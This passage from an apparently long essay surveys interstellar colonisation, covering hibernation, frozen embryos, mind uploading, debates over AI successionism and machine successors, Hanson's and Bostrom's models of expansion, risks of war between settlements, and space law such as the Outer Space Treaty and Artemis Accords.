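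Chrysalis would take about 400 years to reach Proxima b, a planet of the nearest star. To arrive by 3026, it would have to leave by 2626 and average a little over 1 per cent of the speed of light. Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025) points out that no engine exists for a ship of this size, so the 400-year figure is as arbitrary as 600 or 4,000 would be. A 600-year trip could still meet the deadline if the ship left by 2426, but a 4,000-year trip would miss it by three millennia. The competition produced detailed ideas about how people might live on the way, but these don't show that anyone could make the trip in 400 years.

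### Sleepers, embryos and copies

A hibernating crew would not need to raise new generations in transit. Bears sleep through the winter with little loss of muscle or bone, but people don't hibernate naturally. Doctors can cool patients by a few degrees for days, and in 2023 researchers at Washington University in St. Louis used ultrasound to keep mice in a hibernation-like state for 24 hours. If hibernation slowed ageing to a quarter of its normal rate, a generous guess, a 210-year trip would age the sleepers by more than 50 years.

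Freezing would stop ageing altogether, but ice crystals and cracks destroy large organs. In the best result so far, a University of Minnesota team in 2023 stored rat kidneys at very low temperature for up to 100 days, then warmed and transplanted them successfully. No one has frozen a whole mammal solid and revived it. Sleepers of either kind would clearly be human, and could arrive remembering Earth. They would need less room than a waking crew, but radiation would keep damaging them, and frozen cells can't repair the damage.

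Frozen embryos are far easier to store. In 2025 an American couple had a son from an embryo that had been frozen for over 30 years. Covering a box of embryos half a metre across with 10 tonnes of shielding per square metre would take only about 110 tonnes of iron, though iron would work less well than the same weight of air or water. The missing technology is an artificial womb that can take an embryo all the way to birth, which nobody has managed with any mammal. Researchers have kept premature lambs alive in an artificial womb for four weeks, and have grown mouse embryos outside the womb for about six days of a 20-day pregnancy.

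Machines would then have to bring the children up. The children would need more than food and safety, since in a trial in Bucharest, orphans whom researchers moved to foster families developed better than those who stayed in institutions. They would be biologically human, and capable machines could teach them human language and customs, which children absorb from whoever raises them. That is one reply to the objection that a society with no human parents or teachers would continue the machines' culture instead of ours. A moral objection to both this plan and worldships is that the planners would choose a hard and confined life for people who couldn't consent. Although no child consents to being born, few parents deliberately choose conditions this restrictive.

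Mind uploading would copy a person's brain into a computer closely enough for the copy to think and remember as that person does. It would suit interstellar travel best of all, because the copy would need no air and could travel as a radio signal at the speed of light once a machine at the destination had built a receiver and a computer. Biologists published a map of a small worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. A 2024 map of a fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has some 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strongly each connection acts. According to Beckstead, Stross thinks it is unsettled whether uploading is possible even in principle.

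People disagree about whether an upload would be human. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* argues that uploaded minds, without bodies and able to share memories directly, would be so different that we would class them as a new species. Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded. Someone who thinks a person consists of memories and character will believe the traveller has arrived. Yet if the scan left the original alive, the person who wanted to go would still be on Earth while a copy explored Proxima b. I don't see how a better scanner could settle which view is right.

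### Stross, the Weinersmiths and Robinson

Stross calculates that sending one person in a two-tonne capsule to Proxima at 10 per cent of the speed of light, and stopping there, would take at least 2 × 10¹⁸ joules. By his own figures, that is about five days of the world's electricity, though he presents it as enormous. His 200-person ship, at 2,000 tonnes and 1 per cent of the speed of light, would need a minimum of about nine times as much, or about 11 days of all the energy humanity now uses. Real engines would waste a great deal of energy, but the energy needed doesn't by itself make the trip hopeless.

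His other points are harder to answer. He allows only ten tonnes of ship per person, while the ring's shielding alone would weigh 6,600 tonnes per person with 200 people aboard. Humans also have no record of keeping institutions stable for centuries in isolation. Even Paul Gilster, who has long promoted interstellar research, wrote in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Conundrum* (2007) that much of what Stross says is true.

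Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, a biologist and a cartoonist, began *A City on Mars* (2023) as enthusiasts and became sceptics during the research. They argue that we know too little about pregnancy, childhood and closed ecosystems to settle even Mars responsibly. Martian soil contains toxic perchlorates, space law leaves ownership unclear, and a settlement too small to support itself would die if deliveries stopped. They recommend decades or more of research before large numbers of people move there. Their argument against settling soon is compatible with reaching another star within a thousand years.

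Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora* (2015) argues that such voyages will always fail. About 2,000 people travel to Tau Ceti, 12 light-years away. Elements their farms need become trapped in unusable forms, bacteria evolve faster than the crew can adapt, and each generation is less healthy than the last. Robinson also argues that a living planet may infect or poison settlers, as happens in the book, while a dead one could take thousands of years to make habitable, during which they would have to survive in shelters much like the ship.

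Biosphere 2 supports Robinson's first point, since its small ecosystem went wrong in ways its designers hadn't expected. But a crew could also recycle air and water chemically, carry reserves of scarce elements and restart a failed farm from frozen seeds. The settlers could avoid the dilemma by building rotating habitats from asteroids instead of living on a planet. They would still have to live in closed systems permanently, so if Robinson is right about those, the habitats would fail too.

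### What a singularity could change

The usual reply to all three objections is that they depend on human biology staying as it is. Early experiments suggest that it can change. Tardigrades, tiny animals that survive extreme radiation, make a protein that protects their DNA. In a 2016 experiment, human cells with the gene for this protein suffered about 40 per cent less X-ray damage. In 2025 researchers temporarily gave mouse tissue the instructions to make the protein, and radiation then broke the tissue's DNA about half as often. If medicine also extended life to several centuries, the people who left Earth could live long enough to arrive.

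Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could bring a century of medical progress in a few years, and perhaps the ability to "radically modify human biology" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*). Stross accepts much of this reply. He deliberately left powerful AI and uploading out of his essay, and told Beckstead that with either he saw no insurmountable obstacle to interstellar colonisation.

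AI can't make children grow up faster, though, so doctors would have to follow some for about 20 years to learn whether they develop normally in a new environment, and follow their descendants for longer. Better models and animal studies would reduce the risk without removing it. If Chrysalis needs 400 years for the trip, a thousand-year limit leaves 600 for preparation, enough for thirty 20-year trials one after another. A singularity would help living travellers most if it started this work early, but they could probably manage without one if people continued the work for centuries.

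### Sending machines instead

Some people think our bodies' limits don't matter, because machines should go in our place. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains that a bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then stops running, though the computer doesn't necessarily delete it. In 2014 Musk hoped humanity was more than a bootloader. By 2025 he wrote that it increasingly appeared to be only that, and in the 2026 post he treats the role as a success.

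The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and thought it meant Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI read it similarly. Mother Jones connected it with AI successionism, the belief that humanity is a stepping stone to a "worthy successor". Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to people, and according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he still voices concern about AI safety. But his other remarks give the critics' reading some support. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from a long interview that Musk would be content if AIs were conscious and intelligent, and seemed less concerned about whether humans survived.

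Robin Hanson gives a more careful argument for machines in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* on Overcoming Bias. He says that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. Humans have evolved mainly through culture for hundreds of thousands of years, he argues, and AIs inherit our culture even though they have no DNA. He concludes that they are literally our descendants and deserve the same indulgence. This may show that "descendant" is a fair word for them, but it doesn't show that we owe them our place. Parents can be proud of their children without agreeing to die for them, and many people care about human beings themselves, not just whatever inherits their habits.

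Émile Torres, a philosopher who opposes all such plans, argues that the debate over AI successors overlooks a wider danger. People who reject AI successors may still want humans to upload themselves or become something radically different, and Torres thinks that would end our species too. On this view, powerful posthumans would have no use for ordinary people and would want the resources those people consumed. This assumes posthumans would keep only what was useful to them, but the risk would be serious if they held all the power and we had guessed wrong about their values.

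The distance to other stars weakens the case for machines replacing people. Machines that settled other stars would not need Earth's resources, and people could stay here, or follow later if the biological problems of the journey were solved. Who controlled the machines before they left would affect people on Earth much more than what the machines built at Proxima Centauri.

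## Would a civilisation that could spread choose to?

If launches became cheap enough, a single determined group could begin colonising the universe while everyone else stayed home. An authority that controlled the launchers could stop them, but probably only while everyone lived around one star. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should go, and space law has barely addressed the question.

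### One willing group

Armstrong and Sandberg, who designed the intergalactic probes, describe five motives for launching them:

- Some groups want to spread. Examples are space enthusiasts such as the British Interplanetary Society, some religious groups, and utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible to exist.
- Others, whether oppressed or criminal, want to escape. If they aim near the edge of the reachable universe, pursuers who leave slightly later can never catch them.
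- Rulers who want to prevent both could send "police probes" to every galaxy first, and so occupy the universe without wanting to use it.
- A civilisation may want insurance. Settling many stars protects it from a nearby supernova, and settling many galaxies protects it from its own wars.
- It may fear that rivals will take the galaxies and use them against it.

Hawking wanted humans to settle space as insurance against extinction, but that requires only a few distant settlements. Fear of rivals could justify taking everything within reach, but that reason is weaker while nobody has found any rivals.

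People who expect advanced civilisations to stay at home usually suggest a reason they would prefer to. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that every group able to launch would have to accept that reason, because one exception is enough to start colonisation.

The strength of this reply depends on the resources a launch requires. No club of enthusiasts could launch a fusion probe today, but a group that controlled a millionth of a full Dyson swarm could send the whole fleet within a thousand years. If ten billion people had equal shares in the swarm, that group would need only 10,000 members. Even if each replicator had to weigh 500 tonnes, the group could launch a probe about every seven and a half years.

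A civilisation might also want to spread but not pay for it. Breakthrough Starshot, for example, stopped after spending at most a quarter of the money its backers had pledged.

An authority could probably enforce a ban on launching probes around one star. A coilgun that fired one fusion probe in 17 minutes would give off heat at about 40,000 times humanity's current rate of energy use, so nobody could fire it in secret. A ban would be much harder to enforce once people had settled other stars, because messages would take years to arrive.

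Armstrong and Sandberg think even a civilisation in full control of its members might expand to keep others from doing so first. Because launching takes so few resources, they argue, taking the universe first always minimises the risk. Their argument leaves out the risk that the probes themselves could become the rivals their makers feared, if copying faults or later redesigns changed their goals.

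### Selection for speed

Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that the first colonists' aims hardly matter if expansion goes on for long enough. He assumes that colonies have different aims, make their own decisions, and keep any empty star they reach first. The colonists who move fastest then occupy the edge of the settled region.

Suppose a settlement that builds for 500 years can launch a million probes, while one that builds for 100 years can launch only a thousand. Suppose also that one probe in a thousand survives a hop of 10 light-years at 10 per cent of *c*. On average, the patient settlement founds a thousand others and the hasty one founds one. But the journey takes only 100 years, so the hasty line completes a hop every 200 years and the patient line every 600. After 6,000 years the hasty line has spread 300 light-years and the patient line 100, so the hasty line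 reaches new stars first.

Hanson writes the number of new settlements that each one founds as

G = N/A

where N is the number of probes it launches and A is the number that must set out for one to survive. The frontier moves at the highest speed that keeps G from falling below 1. If G were higher, some colonists could trade part of that growth for speed and pull ahead. Frontier settlers would therefore spend everything they could on launching, and nearly all their probes would fail to arrive.

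They would also value tough probes highly. If a trillion ordinary probes must set out for one to survive, a million would be enough if each were twice as tough, and a thousand if each were four times as tough. Under constant risk, each doubling of toughness reduces the number needed to its square root.

Selection of this kind needs many generations. If each settlement spent 500 years building before launching the next, humanity could found only two generations of settlements by 3026, so Hanson's model is a poor guide to the next thousand years. Armstrong and Sandberg make a similar objection on a larger scale, since their long-range probes could put the last colony as few as two steps from the original culture. Sandberg acknowledges that faster designs are possible, so competition within the civilisation might still lead to different strategies.

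Hanson finds cases, relevant to a singularity, in which colonists should not leave until growth at home slows down. While an economy doubles every year, waiting a year doubles the number of probes it can launch. Humanity's power use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. If growth slowed only at that point, this reason to wait would last 44 years with yearly doubling, or 440 years with a doubling every ten years.

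In a 2012 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman imagines "Eudaimonians", who fill star systems with happy people, competing with "Locusts", who care only about expanding. The Locusts' advantage could be small, because the Eudaimonians could expand just as fast and create the happy lives later, behind the frontier. They would lose ground only if they spent resources on living well at the frontier.

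In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. If they spread before agreeing on rules, it may be too late to impose any. Enforceable property rights in empty stars would remove the reward for arriving first, but Hanson thinks they would be hard to enforce against probes moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

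The futurist John Smart has proposed, in his transcension hypothesis, that advanced civilisations turn inward instead of spreading. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued something similar in 1984. He thought the distances between stars would limit growth, and that only civilisations that replaced material growth with non-material goals would survive.

Hanson's model suggests why such a change might not last across many colonies: any that turned inward would leave the next stars to colonies that kept expanding. But to be right about humanity, the hypothesis has to hold for only one civilisation, which could decide to stay at home while it still lived around one star, and enforce the decision.

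### Lives lost by waiting

The best-known moral case for expansion comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. He took the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes ours, and assumed that it has 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by each star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

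minds at once. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom also gives a figure for people who doubt that simulated minds are possible. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour haste. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. If settlement would last a billion years, raising the chance of achieving it by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years. Ord's estimate of how fast the reachable universe shrinks would raise that to about 50 million years. Someone who wants the largest number of happy lives should therefore try to prevent human extinction, and hurry only where haste adds no risk.

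The argument depends on counting a life that never begins as a loss. Under a person-affecting view, we have duties mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Bostrom calculates that the loss from extinction would then be about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people alive when he was writing. That would be a terrible disaster, but it would be comparable with poverty or disease and would not override every other concern.

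Bostrom adds that if there is even a 1 per cent chance that a singularity or a medical breakthrough would let people alive today enjoy the results of colonisation, they have an enormous amount to gain, though they would have to live long enough to see it. Someone with a person-affecting view might therefore accept some extra danger to everyone in exchange for faster progress, a trade his main argument rules out.

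Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, argues in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that a slow timetable hardly reduces the stakes. He thinks people could develop the technology to settle the Galaxy this century. If it took 100,000 years instead, the difference would be less than a pixel wide on a chart of the Galaxy's history, and we would still be living just before a mostly lifeless galaxy filled up.

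He thinks the probability that expansion never happens, for reasons such as extinction or lack of interest, is more than half, but that it would be strange to call this almost certain. He also warns that whoever runs the expansion might fix the values of its settlements for billions of years. His argument doesn't support a thousand-year deadline, and he doesn't claim that expansion would be good, especially if it prevented other life from arising.

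### War between settlements

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, makes the fullest case against colonisation in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues that using space as a route for long-range missiles has already made nuclear war more likely, and that colonies would add other severe threats. He still supports some space activity, according to *Should We Boldly Go?*, a review of the book in Law & Liberty, but wants a smaller programme directed at problems on Earth.

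In *Book review* (2023), Bayesian Investor, a self-described adversary, praises most of the book as scholarly but objects that Deudney gives little support for his prediction that his own policies would work better. The missile argument also applies to weapons that pass through space whether or not anyone lives there, so it supports arms control more directly than a ban on settlement.

Émile Torres developed the argument about war in a 2018 article for Nautilus. Evolution and, much faster, technology would turn the people of distant settlements into different species with cultures that the others could hardly understand. The settlements would not trust one another, and each would build defences that its neighbours might mistake for preparations to attack. Scholars of international relations call this problem the security dilemma.

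States usually prevent such violence among their citizens with police and courts, but a government spread across light-years could not respond in time. Earth would learn of an attack on a settlement 20 light-years away after 20 years, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 to get there. Torres thinks deterrence would fail too, because nobody could be sure which of the many possible attackers to punish. Even a peaceful settlement might then strike first out of fear.

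In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. An invading fleet would arrive far from its supplies, and the defenders could destroy anything worth taking. Raiders would do better to visit one of the billions of undefended stars. He also argues that people who redesigned themselves could leave behind the aggression they inherited from evolution. He adds that if differences between peoples did make war inevitable, war would be more likely on Earth, where enemies are within easy reach, and preventing it would mean suppressing diversity there too.

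His point about plunder is convincing, but an attacker who only wanted to destroy a rival wouldn't need a fleet. If the 15-tonne fusion probe hit a planet at 80 per cent of the speed of light, it would release as much energy as 215 billion tonnes of TNT. Defenders ten light-years from the launcher would have two and a half years' warning, if they were watching. Settlers living in thousands of separate habitats would be harder to destroy this way than settlers on a planet.

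### Spreading suffering

Bostrom assumes that most future lives would be worth living, because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide decent conditions. But it might not choose to, just as rich countries could give their farm animals much better lives and don't.

Torres worries that someone would run simulations full of minds in agony, or create new biospheres where wild animals starve and eat one another. If one life in a million were miserable, the supercluster population Bostrom estimates would include 10³² miserable lives at a time.

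Ćirković answers that this leaves out the happy lives that might outweigh the miserable ones. He adds that wild animals will go on suffering on Earth if people stay here, and that aliens who colonised space instead might be crueller than we are. His first answer will not persuade anyone who thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering. The comparison with aliens matters less if none are within reach. But people who want to reduce suffering also have a reason to influence any expansion that others attempt, even if they would rather it didn't happen.

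### Who can own an asteroid?

Under Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation" by claims of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. More than 110 countries have ratified the treaty, including every major space power. As worded, it bars any country from claiming Mercury or a planet of Proxima Centauri. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

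The treaty doesn't settle who owns material mined in space. Hindustan Times' *No country owns the Moon* explains that a 2015 American law lets citizens own the resources they recover in space, but disclaims sovereignty over where those resources are found. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, likewise treat mining as compatible with Article II. They also allow "safety zones" around operations to prevent interference.

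According to International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?*, 76 countries had signed the Artemis Accords by the end of September 2026. Critics think the Accords bypass the United Nations and in effect let countries claim resources. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have put mining under international management, but no major space power joined.

Separating the material from the territory makes sense for a box of lunar soil, but much less sense for a self-copying factory that turns a whole asteroid into machinery, because extracting all the material also uses up the territory.

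The Outer Space Treaty has no court or police force to enforce it, according to Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026). Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, call it "deeply aspirational" but weak. On 6 September 2026, Donald Trump posted "The Moon Is Ours" with a picture of an American flag on the Moon.

Countries are still negotiating rules for space resources. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that the UN's space committee planned six extra meetings, the first on 24 September. But *Is space a Global Common?* (Martinez and Johnson, 2026) finds that fewer countries now accept the idea of space as a global commons, which makes it a poor foundation for new rules.

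### Proposals to delay

*How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) argues for restricting large claims to resources in space before anyone can make them. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country or company with a temporary lead in technology could capture much of that energy and outgrow everyone else without a war. Decisions about resources beyond the Solar System could last even longer.

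Forethought's suggestions include bans on using more than a set quantity of space resources, a requirement for international approval, and informal norms. Some would take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. New laws could also require international agreement for travel beyond the Solar System, or allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. Forethought admits that it has not examined these ideas in depth and that some may do harm. A follow-up essay, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, again lists "deep space governance" among its priorities.

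The 1 per cent trigger might leave little time. If the space economy doubled every year while Earth's stood still, it would grow from 1 per cent of Earth's economy to the same size in under seven years. Countries would need to agree on the rules beforehand, because negotiations over the Moon have already taken decades.

Getting that agreement is the main difficulty. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that a serious delay might need more cooperation than is feasible, given the commercial and military rewards of moving first. It suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property and settle disputes. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Homesteading the Final Frontier* objects that unclear property rights already hold back development, and argues that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty can be read as banning only national claims. An opinion piece, Blaze Media's *Trump's space order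 shows why the Outer Space Treaty must go*, calls for the United States to leave the treaty, which any member can do with a year's notice.

A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* raises a different objection, that growth on Earth alone might give one country a decisive lead before limits on space resources could matter. The post's author replies that the leader might also gain by blocking others' access to space. If so, rules about access could matter more than rules about mining.

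Waiting would put very little of the universe out of reach, because the reachable region shrinks so slowly. The greater danger is that a temporary ban becomes permanent and leaves everyone on one vulnerable planet. Forethought recommends that major new laws expire unless governments renew them. That would suit rules on mining better than rules on interstellar probes, because if someone launched probes once a ban expired, a later government could stop them only if their makers had built them to accept new commands.
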